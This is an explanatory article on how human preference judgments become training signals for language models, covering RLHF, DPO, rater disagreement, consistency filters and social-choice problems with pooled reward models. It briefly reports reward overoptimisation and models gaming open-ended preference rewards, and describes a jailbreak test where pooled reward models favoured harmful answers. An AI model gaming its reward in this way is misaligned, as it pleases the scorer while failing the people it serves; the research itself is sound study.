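# Human preferences that differ between people and change over time, and how AI training data keeps up with them

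## How human judgments become a training signal

Preference data records which of two or more AI answers to a prompt a person judged better, or how highly the person rated an answer. Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on this data to bring the models' answers closer to what people want. The people who supply the judgments, called raters, may be paid contractors or ordinary users. They disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, and their standards change over time. The common training methods nevertheless fit one fixed set of preferences to all their judgments.

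Human judgment enters late in training. A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, but this alone does not make it a good assistant. Developers would like to score each answer automatically and train toward high scores, but for many requests nobody can write the scoring rule. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a funny reply, because criteria for humour that a program could apply are very hard to write. People can still tell which of two jokes is better without such criteria.

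Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such choices to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that better fitted a short description of the task. Each choice took three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a scoring rule. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method to make GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, follow written requests. They called the result InstructGPT, and much later work used their procedure as a template.

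### From the rater's screen to the dataset

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) uses the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Answer A describes people who built a special rocket, walked around on the moon and came home safely. Answer B describes the Apollo program and a spacecraft that descended to the surface to collect samples. A rater reads both and chooses A. This is called a pairwise comparison, and its training record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

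Raters judge answers partly by taste and partly by rating instructions, which are written guidance on what counts as a better answer. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The researchers acknowledge that InstructGPT therefore reflects their own preferences as well as the contractors'. To get more comparisons from each prompt, they had the contractors rank between four and nine answers to it. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

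Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes rating screens with five or eight grades, from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. Developers commonly reduce the grade to A or B before training, which discards the strength of the preference. The answer labeled "chosen" was only preferred to the alternative on the screen, and both may have been wrong.

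Usually only one person judges each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues did this for most of their comparisons to save money. When they measured agreement, the contractors who produced the training data made the same choice about 73% of the time.

### Turning choices into scores

A training algorithm needs a number for each new answer, but the dataset contains only past choices. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, on this preference data to give each answer a score that predicts human judgment. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and answer.

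The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. If the two moon-landing answers, A and B, score 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the predicted chance that a rater will choose A is about 69%. Adding 5 to both scores would not change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

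The scores come from fitting the formula to the recorded choices. Training makes a quantity called the loss as small as possible, and for one comparison the loss is

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, a rater who chooses A adds 0.37 to the loss, and a rater who chooses B adds 1.17. Each choice also produces a gradient that changes the gap between the scores, and its size equals the probability the model gave the other option. A vote for A widens the gap with a gradient of 0.31, and a vote for B narrows it with a gradient of 0.69.

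Suppose 100 raters judge the pair and 60 choose A. If p is the predicted probability of A, the loss is lowest when 60 × (1 − p) = 40 × p, which gives p = 0.6. The score gap that yields this probability is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A unanimous vote has no best-fitting gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never passes 95%, however far apart the scores are.

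Real datasets rarely contain 100 votes on one pair. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts, so it had to generalise from one rater's view of an answer to another rater's view of a similar answer. It was about as accurate as could be expected, given that raters agree 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in those four groups and 69.6% of choices by raters in the group left out.

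### Training the language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work as an automatic judge. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In symbols, training looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer generated by π, and π₀ is the starting model, normally one already trained to imitate good example answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's answers have moved from those of π₀. The constant β controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

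The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those that raters judged. If training optimises the reward model's score too hard, the score keeps rising while true human approval falls. This failure is called overoptimisation.

β also determines how much a small gap in scores affects how often the trained model writes each answer. The exact solution to the objective, which real training only approximates, multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the starting model was equally likely to write A or B, the 0.41 gap from the 60–40 vote makes the trained model write A 1.5 times as often as B when β = 1, which happens to match the vote, and about 58 times as often when β = 0.1.

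Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can run this solution backwards. If the best model follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the model: r equals β ln(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the shared term cancels, and there is no need for a separate reward model. The method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and its loss for one comparison is

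loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

DPO trains the model to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one more than the starting model did, with the largest corrections where the model's ranking is most wrong. Lambert, who has built several open models with DPO, estimates that it achieves roughly 80% or more of the final performance for far less cost and effort.

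### Preference data beside other signals in 2026

In 2022 human comparisons were the main signal in post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text. They are now one of three main signals, along with automatic checks and rubrics. For mathematics and code, developers can check the final answer or run the tests, and Lambert describes a general shift of computing power toward training on such checks. *Rubrics* are written scoring criteria for a given prompt, such as factual correctness or the right tone, which a judge, typically another language model, applies to an answer. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a program can verify, while preference-based reward models apply broadly but need preference data and can be opaque. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics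 and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of one current eight-stage recipe, which a team at Amazon applied to an open model. The model first imitates example answers, then trains on mathematics and code with automatic checks, then on instruction following with a rubric, then on three kinds of tool use. The team put RLHF last to limit the model's exposure to preference scores for open-ended writing, which are the reward a model can most easily learn to game. RLHF still raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 38.6% to 53.0%. The team collected no new human judgments for any of the eight stages. This is a single open recipe, and closed laboratories may well work differently.

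Human raters also supply a smaller share of the preference data than they used to. Lambert says that much of the feedback now comes from AI models that compare answers in a rater's place, though he notes in his textbook that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown. He says the industry still uses human preferences but focuses on them less. Rubrics may also depend on human preferences. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes the rubric and another applies it, and both are rewarded for picking the answer that a preference dataset lists as the winner.

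### One scoring function that does not change

The score r in these formulas depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on who the rater was or when they made the choice. The formulas therefore assume that all judgments come from one scoring function and that this function does not change over time.

Chaudhari and colleagues point out that assuming one scoring function amounts to averaging the preferences of everyone who gave feedback, and supposes that a person would always give the same answer the same score. They think a spread of possible scores for each answer would be more faithful. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out that standard RLHF and DPO treat real changes in preferences over time as noise in the data, and they propose a scoring function that also depends on the date.

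The Bradley–Terry model predicts a probability, so it allows for disagreement, but it treats all disagreement as random variation around a shared score. The 60 votes for the rocket story and the 40 for the Apollo facts could have other causes.

If 60 of 100 raters choose the story and 40 choose the facts, the split may reflect variation between people, where each rater has a firm preference and would choose the same way tomorrow. It may instead reflect variation within one person at one time, where every rater is torn and would pick the story six times in ten if asked repeatedly on the same afternoon. Researchers measure this by test–retest consistency, which is how often a person gives the same judgment when shown the same item again. The split may also reflect variation over time, where the 40 votes for the facts are two years old, the 60 for the story are recent, and everybody agreed at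 each date. *Preference drift* is a change over time in the judgments that the same kind of comparison receives, whatever its cause. The raters may have changed their minds, or the company may have hired different raters or rewritten the rating instructions.

The best-fitting gap is 0.41 in all of these cases, but the formula correctly describes only the torn raters. A developer who collects more votes from them gets a better estimate of a preference they share. If the raters are split into two firm camps, more votes only measure the size of the camps more exactly, and the score still describes neither camp. If preferences have drifted, the old votes pull the score toward a view that nobody holds any more.

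Differences between raters, changes of mind and near-indifference are hard to tell apart in practice. A rater who reverses a choice after a year may have changed her mind, or she may have been nearly indifferent both times. Judging which is more likely requires knowing how often she reverses herself within a day, and that takes repeated judgments recorded with the rater's name and the date. Most of InstructGPT's data has only one judgment per comparison, so nobody can tell for a given pair whether a different rater, or the same rater on another day, would have chosen the other answer.

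## Why raters disagree with each other and with themselves

The contractors who trained InstructGPT worked from the same detailed instructions and still made different choices about 27% of the time. The possible causes need different remedies. The contractors may have wanted different things from an answer, understood the instructions differently or imagined different users writing the prompt. Some may have skimmed the answers, or had no preference and picked one because the task required it.

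### Values and tastes

People who read the same answer with equal care may want different things from it. To study such differences, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023 the participants filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from an AI system, then together held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something tied to their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100, without any guidance on what makes an answer good.

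In the survey, participants mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They agreed much less on the importance of an AI being aligned with values, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

The ranking of the models depended on who was rating and what they had talked about. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans' ratings counted, and Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants from Africa. No model could please a majority, and even the one that American participants chose most often would be a person's favourite only 45% of the time when shown beside three others picked at random.

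Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings of the top ten. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two regions may partly reflect what people there asked about. The researchers reduced this problem by balancing the types of conversation and examining prompts that many people shared, such as versions of "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked. People's preferences still differed on these shared prompts.

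*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 requests to an AI system for harmfulness, from 0 to 100, which makes their ratings easier to compare. Raters disagreed most about requests of moderate to high harm. People with more experience of toxic behaviour online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. However, the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% once the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the request explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation in their data lies between requests, which limits how much traits could explain. Even so, a developer can predict little about a rater's ratings from her age, education and politics alone.

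### Different readings of the task

Raters who share the same values can still disagree because they interpret the question differently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Suppose a user has just lost her job and asks what to do. One answer lists the benefits she can claim, and the other is mainly sympathetic. Two raters may agree on which answer is more informative and which is kinder, but choose differently because they take "helpful" to mean different things.

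Psychologists say that a question lacks *measurement invariance* when it measures different things in different groups of people. The usual remedy is to rewrite the question, which for a rating task means rewriting the instructions. Training a separate reward model for each rater would only preserve the misunderstanding. In practice, it is hard to separate how a rater interprets the instructions from what she values, since she may choose the sympathetic answer because she believes a person in trouble needs sympathy most.

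The prompt can also be ambiguous. One request that divided the *PluriHarms* raters was for the objects that the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. A nurse, a researcher or someone in danger might ask this. Raters who imagine different people asking could give very different scores even if they agree completely on what each person should be told. If this is why they disagree, adding a sentence about who is asking should bring their scores closer together.

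### The format of the question

A judgment can also depend on whether the rater sees one answer or two. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) investigated whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the raters or the task. They took 720 prompts with two answers each from a dataset published by Anthropic, and 33 computer science graduate students judged the answers in two formats. In one, a student rated each answer alone from 1 to 5. In the other, the student saw both answers, picked the better one or neither, and rated how large the difference was. Two students judged each item, and the instructions deliberately did not define "quality".

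Neither format produced clearly better agreement between students. Two students made the same choice 59% of the time when they compared answers directly, and 54% of the time when the researchers inferred the choice from separate ratings. More surprisingly, a student's own ratings and direct choice implied the same preference only 60% of the time, so changing the format altered the result about as often as changing the student did. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the formats, but in 12% of cases a student rated one answer higher and chose the other.

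The items on which the students strongly disagreed also changed with the format, and the two sets overlapped by about 25%. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that an item's difficulty depends more on the task's design than on the item itself. Their data support this only weakly. With two raters per item, one careless judgment can make an item look contentious, so the two sets would differ somewhat even if the format had stayed the same. No student repeated a format either, so the 60% figure combines the effect of the format with ordinary inconsistency. A third round in one of the original formats would have separated the two effects.

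The researchers also had language models with up to 8 billion parameters judge the same items. The items the models disagreed on overlapped by less than 7% with the items the students disagreed on, so disagreement among models of this size is a poor predictor of where people will disagree.

Psychologists knew about format effects long before chatbots. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described *preference reversals*, in which people choose A over B but put a higher number on B. In their best-known examples, many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small win over one with a small chance of a large win, but set a higher price on the second bet. People give more weight to the odds when they choose and to the amount they could win when they set a price.

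Slovic concluded in a 1995 article on "the construction of preference" that people often have no complete ranking of the options, so they build a preference when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant. The wording of a question therefore affects their answers. People respond differently to a treatment described as having a "90% survival rate" than to the same treatment described as having a "10% mortality rate".

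A constructed preference still carries some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on this as a weak preference for A. Problems arise when the choice depends on something the model should not learn, such as which answer appeared first.

### Inattention and missing opinions

Some ratings are mistakes. Models in PRISM occasionally malfunctioned and repeated the user's message word for word. One participant scored one such answer 1 and another 47, and she had apparently not read the one she scored 47.

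A careful rater may also have no opinion to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published a study of surveys that had asked the same people the same questions more than once. On several political issues, people's earlier answers poorly predicted their later ones. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion on these issues and answered anyway, and such answers became known as *non-attitudes*. Later researchers suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The distribution of answers changes greatly when a survey offers "don't know" as an option.

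A rater who must pick A or B is under similar pressure, though her task is often easier because she is comparing two concrete texts, and one may be obviously better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many such comparisons rest on stable preferences. They worry about judgments on harm, political neutrality or controversial advice, where a rater may be considering the question for the first time.

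### Testing whether a rating reflects a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They sort ratings into four types. The examples below are all from PRISM, and in each, one person scored the same answer more than once.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
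| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater builds a judgment from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
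| Measurement artifact | The rater was confused or inattentive, or the task was faulty | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 91 and 50 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may not be settled yet | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

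One proposal is to test raters' consistency in four ways: ask the same question again later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or ask several different questions that involve the same value. The first three tests measure how often a rater gives the same answer to a repeated item. On a 100-point scale, answers up to 15 points apart count as the same. None of the four tests detects different readings of the instructions, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will still be consistent. Detecting those differences requires interviews or statistical comparisons of how different groups respond to each item.

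Existing datasets contain few deliberate repeats, so the researchers looked for accidental ones. In PRISM they found 683 pairs in which one person had rated answers to very similar prompts, and in 136 of these (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. The answers were identical in only 65 of the 136, and a person may have good reasons to score different answers differently. In 44 of those 65, the answers also came from the same model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

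The researchers examined only inconsistent pairs and say they cannot estimate how common each type is overall, so the 25 non-attitudes do not mean that 57% of all PRISM ratings lack a real opinion. The classification closely followed the content. The researchers labelled as non-attitudes all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and the like, 7 of the 8 factual cases, and none of the 18 cases about subjective questions, contested values or creative and analytical tasks. This is partly a matter of definition, since they used the label where they could not imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. Still, their clearest evidence of missing opinions comes from small talk, while their argument is mainly about values. Even the greeting scores may not show missing opinions, because PRISM showed answers side by side, and a plain "Hi there!" could lose points next to a warmer one.

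Rewording requests gave stronger evidence that raters disagree with themselves. *PluriHarms* contains three pairs of requests that, according to the researcher who compared them, differ only in wording. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software had average scores of 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. These differences cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at averages would have missed them.

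The most extreme case was a rater who gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. The two requests had average scores of 80 and 65. But one mentions ignoring alarms and the other presents the aim as maximising power output, so some raters may have responded to a real difference. In four further pairs, one request was meant to be worse than the other, and raters scored the pair clearly the wrong way round 7.9% of the time.

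### What a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. This is their most quoted result, but the details in the paper support smaller effects.

The more consistent half of the *PluriHarms* raters gave scores averaging 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half did. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

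To reach a verdict on each request, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took a majority vote on whether the request scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%, which may be where the published figure comes from. *PluriHarms* deliberately includes an unusually large number of borderline requests, whose verdicts flip easily, so a typical dataset would probably show fewer changes.

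An effect of 11% would still matter if the filter removed only people without real views. Whether it does so depends on how it measures inconsistency. The *PluriHarms* raters saw each request once, so the researchers could not check whether they repeated themselves. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = (variance of a rater's scores within a theme) / (variance expected in random groups of her scores of the same size)

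A value near 1 means her scores within a theme vary as much as a random selection of her scores would. The researchers interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and a value well below 1 as a sign of stable ones.

Two imaginary raters, Anna and Beth, score five requests on the same theme, ranging from harmless to dangerous. Anna considers the whole topic off limits and gives scores of 88, 89, 90, 91 and 92. Beth considers what each request would enable and gives scores of 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95. The variance is 2 for Anna and 1,170 for Beth. If random groups of five scores have a variance of 1,000 for both raters, Anna's inconsistency is 0.002 and Beth's is 1.17. The filter keeps Anna and removes Beth, although Beth may have the more considered view and might give the same scores next week.

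This is a realistic worry, because Li and colleagues built *PluriHarms* to cover the full range from benign to harmful. It also suggests another explanation for the correlation of −0.65 that Ghafouri and colleagues found between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score. They conclude that unstable judgments lean towards permissiveness, but a rater who condemns everything within a serious theme will have both low variance and a high average, so the correlation could arise even if every rater's views were perfectly stable.

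The researchers found that age, gender, politics and psychological traits explain almost none of the raters' inconsistency. Filtering out inconsistent raters is therefore unlikely to exclude a particular demographic group, but it can still exclude a particular opinion. In this dataset, it mostly removes lenient raters. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

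### Disagreement as noise or as information

Other researchers want to keep the variation. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish annotation errors, such as misclicks and misread instructions, from *human label variation*, or legitimate disagreement between people. They cite a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error.

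Xu and colleagues think developers should preserve this variation even if doing so doesn't improve the model, because it reflects the diversity of human values. They ask developers to recruit raters who resemble the people the model will serve, and to publish each rater's judgments rather than only a majority label or an average. Where a system has to reach one decision, they suggest following courts, which issue a binding ruling and record dissenting opinions.

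Ghafouri and colleagues and Xu and colleagues all want to preserve genuine differences and reduce errors, but they disagree about judgments that nobody has tested. A developer who assumes that these express real views may train the model on arbitrary scores for greetings, while one who assumes that variable scores are noise removes people like Beth from the data. The second mistake is harder to undo once the developer has deleted the judgments, which is a good reason to keep them and decide later how much weight to give them.

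Asking raters the same question again would, in many cases, show whether they hold firm views or are torn. With the 60–40 split over the moon-landing answers, two raters picked at random will agree 52% of the time, because 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A rater with a firm view will agree with herself far more often than that, while a torn one will repeat her answer only 52% of the time. The second question has to come soon after the first, but late enough that the rater is not just remembering her answer.

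The same check would show what kind of raters the *PluriHarms* filter removes. If raters like Beth give roughly the same scores in a second round, and score new requests by the same standard, they have real views and the filter is wrong to exclude them. If their scores change arbitrarily each time, Ghafouri and colleagues are right about them.

Asking raters the same question again does not reveal why a stable disagreement exists. A developer can look for the cause by defining "helpful" more precisely. If the raters then agree more, they had been reading the word differently, and if they still disagree, the cause is more likely a difference in what they value. Rewording the prompt or swapping the order of the answers tests for constructed preferences, which should shift even when raters pay full attention. A "no preference" button helps identify people who never had an opinion, although some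 who are torn between two good answers will press it too. Asking for a short reason can help separate these two groups, since a person who is torn can usually say what is good about each answer.

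## What a single reward model learns from people who disagree

A pooled reward model is fitted to the judgments of all raters together. Given the 60–40 moon-landing vote, it learns the same gap between the two answers' scores whether the raters form two firm camps or are all torn. Which kind of disagreement it is matters once a language model trains on the score, because with β = 0.1 the language model writes the more popular answer about 98% of the time. Torn raters lose almost nothing, but if there are two camps, 40% of people nearly always get the answer they rejected.

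Pooling also hides how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this with two imaginary populations that choose between answers A and B. Everyone gives A a utility of 0, where utility measures how much a person values an answer. In one population, half the people give B a utility of 3 and half give it −1, so B is better on average. In the other, half give B a utility of 1 and half give it −3, so A is better on average. If people always choose the answer they value more, the votes split 50–50 in both populations. An algorithm given only the votes has to rank A and B the same way in both cases, so its ranking is wrong for at least one population, however much data it has.

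Some developers discard even more information by collecting several votes on each pair and keeping only the majority choice. A 51–49 split then looks the same as a unanimous vote. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that training on such labels rewards a language model as much for taking a decisive position when raters are split as when they agree.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, the date, or the instructions she was following. They imagine a company that builds an assistant for college applicants and asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers have high incomes and prefer other content. The reward model has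 no information about income, so it learns to score Pell Grant information low, which helps most customers slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

Their main theorem is that a pooled reward model learns to rank answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the sum of the vote shares it wins against each of the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

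The proof starts from the Bradley–Terry loss. Each comparison pushes an answer's score up or down, and at the best fit these pushes cancel out. For every answer a, this means

sum over other answers c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over other answers c of P(a preferred to c)

The left side is the total share of votes the model predicts for a, and the right side is a's actual total, its Borda count. The fitted model must match this total for every answer, even if its predictions for individual pairs are wrong.

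Suppose that A has a higher Borda count than B but the model scores A no higher than B. The model then predicts that A does no better than B against any other answer, and that A wins at most half of the votes when the two are compared. A's predicted total therefore cannot exceed B's. But the predicted totals equal the actual ones, and A's actual total is higher, so the model must score A higher than B.

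Real datasets meet these conditions only roughly. InstructGPT's rankings cover every pair of answers to a prompt, but each ranking usually came from a single contractor, so the reward model pooled different people's preferences mostly by generalising across similar prompts. The theorem describes the minimum of the loss function, which a real reward model may not reach.

### How a third answer changes the winner

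Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, then B, then C, and the other 40% rank them B, then C, then A. A beats B with 60% of the votes and beats C with 60%, so a majority prefers A to either alternative. The Borda counts are

- A: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- B: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4
- C: 0.4 + 0.0 = 0.4

The reward model therefore gives B the highest score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, which imply the following predictions.

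| Comparison | Actual vote | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts the wrong winner between A and B, even with unlimited data on that pair, because no three scores can reproduce all three votes and the scores that fit best overall get this one wrong.

If the developer never collects comparisons with C, the data contains only the 60–40 vote between A and B, and the model prefers A, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Comparisons with C affect the result because the Borda count adds up places, and these comparisons show that the minority ranks A two places below B while the majority ranks B only one place below A.

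The ranking also depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A moves back into first place. Adding an answer almost identical to C instead widens B's lead, raising B's total to 2.4 and A's to only 1.8. This could easily happen by accident, because language models often produce several similar answers to one prompt. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites work from 2025 which found that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make the result robust to such copies.

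B is not obviously the wrong winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example in which 60% of people give A a utility of 10 and the rest give it 0, while nearly everyone gives B a utility of 3. A's average is 6 and B's is 2.8, yet the pooled model ranks B above A. If the 60% instead valued A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the 40% valued A at 0 and B at 1, the vote between A and B would still be 60–40. But A's average would be 0.6 and B's would be 0.94, so ranking B above A would be correct.

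Voting theorists have long known that people can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. If the 60% in the original example pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 0.8, C's rises to 1.0, and A wins with 1.2. Paid raters seldom have a reason to do this, and they would have to guess how everyone else votes. An organised group of users rating a public chatbot might have both the motive and the information to do so.

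### Pooling two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a case in which the hidden context is the instructions given to raters. They used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful answer in the other. They trained one reward model on each kind of judgment and one on the mixture, then ran all three on 187 pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair contained a safe answer and a harmful one.

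Training one reward model on the pooled helpfulness and harmlessness data kept most of the helpfulness but lost much of the safety. The pooled model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 52.4% for the one trained only on helpfulness. On ordinary requests, it predicted which answer raters found more helpful 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 49.5% for the harmlessness model, which was no better than guessing.

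The researchers had to alter the data to get this effect. In the original dataset, most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which standard applied. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard, so that the prompt no longer indicated which one applied. Pooling is therefore less harmful when the prompt shows what the raters were looking for, though it rarely shows who the raters were.

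### Conditions that a fair rule should meet

Social choice theory studies rules that combine many people's preferences into one decision. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options from voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once, unless one voter dictates the result. One condition is that the order of A and B should depend only on how people rank A against B. The Borda count violates it, as the example with C shows. Every rule without a dictator breaks at least one of these conditions, so it matters which ones a reward model breaks and whether another method could meet them.

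*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines two conditions. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the final ranking does too. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the final ranking is that one. In the example with C, the majority ranking is A, B, C, but the reward model returns B, A, C, so it violates majority consistency. It still ranks B above C, as every rater does. With freely chosen scores, the Borda count always satisfies Pareto optimality.

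Real reward models cannot choose scores freely, because they have to score answers nobody has rated. Ge and colleagues therefore study models that compute the score as a weighted sum of an answer's features. They assume that each rater's ranking also comes from such a sum and that the raters supply complete rankings. Under these assumptions, they prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry loss, or any other loss in a broad family of convex functions, can violate both conditions.

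A pooled model can contradict a unanimous preference. A version of their construction has two features, detail and informality. Answer X has 2 units of detail and 1 of informality, Y has 1 of each, and Z has none. The 60% majority likes both features, with weights of 1 on detail and 5 on informality, so it ranks X first, then Y, then Z. The minority dislikes both, with weights of −10 and −5, so its ranking is the reverse. The best-fitting pooled model has weights of about 0.27 on detail and 0 on informality.

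If any of these answers is changed to have a little less detail and equally more informality, both groups approve. The majority values informality more than detail, and the minority dislikes detail more than informality. Yet the pooled model lowers the score. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the proof includes pairs of nearly identical answers like these in the data, so the model contradicts a preference that every rater reported.

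The result depends on fixed features, but developers usually also retrain the network that produces them, and a large network might learn a feature that captures the trade-off. Ge and colleagues also construct a rule for weighted sums that satisfies both conditions, so the failure comes from the loss and is avoidable. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a more practical algorithm, also limited to weighted sums, that breaks the two conditions less often than Bradley–Terry on synthetic and real preference data.

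### How far average satisfaction can fall

A rule can break a fairness condition without making anybody much worse off. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by *distortion*:

distortion = (highest average utility that any policy could achieve) / (average utility that the method achieves)

A policy here gives the probability of writing each answer. A method's overall distortion is its highest distortion for any possible population, with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average satisfaction they could have had.

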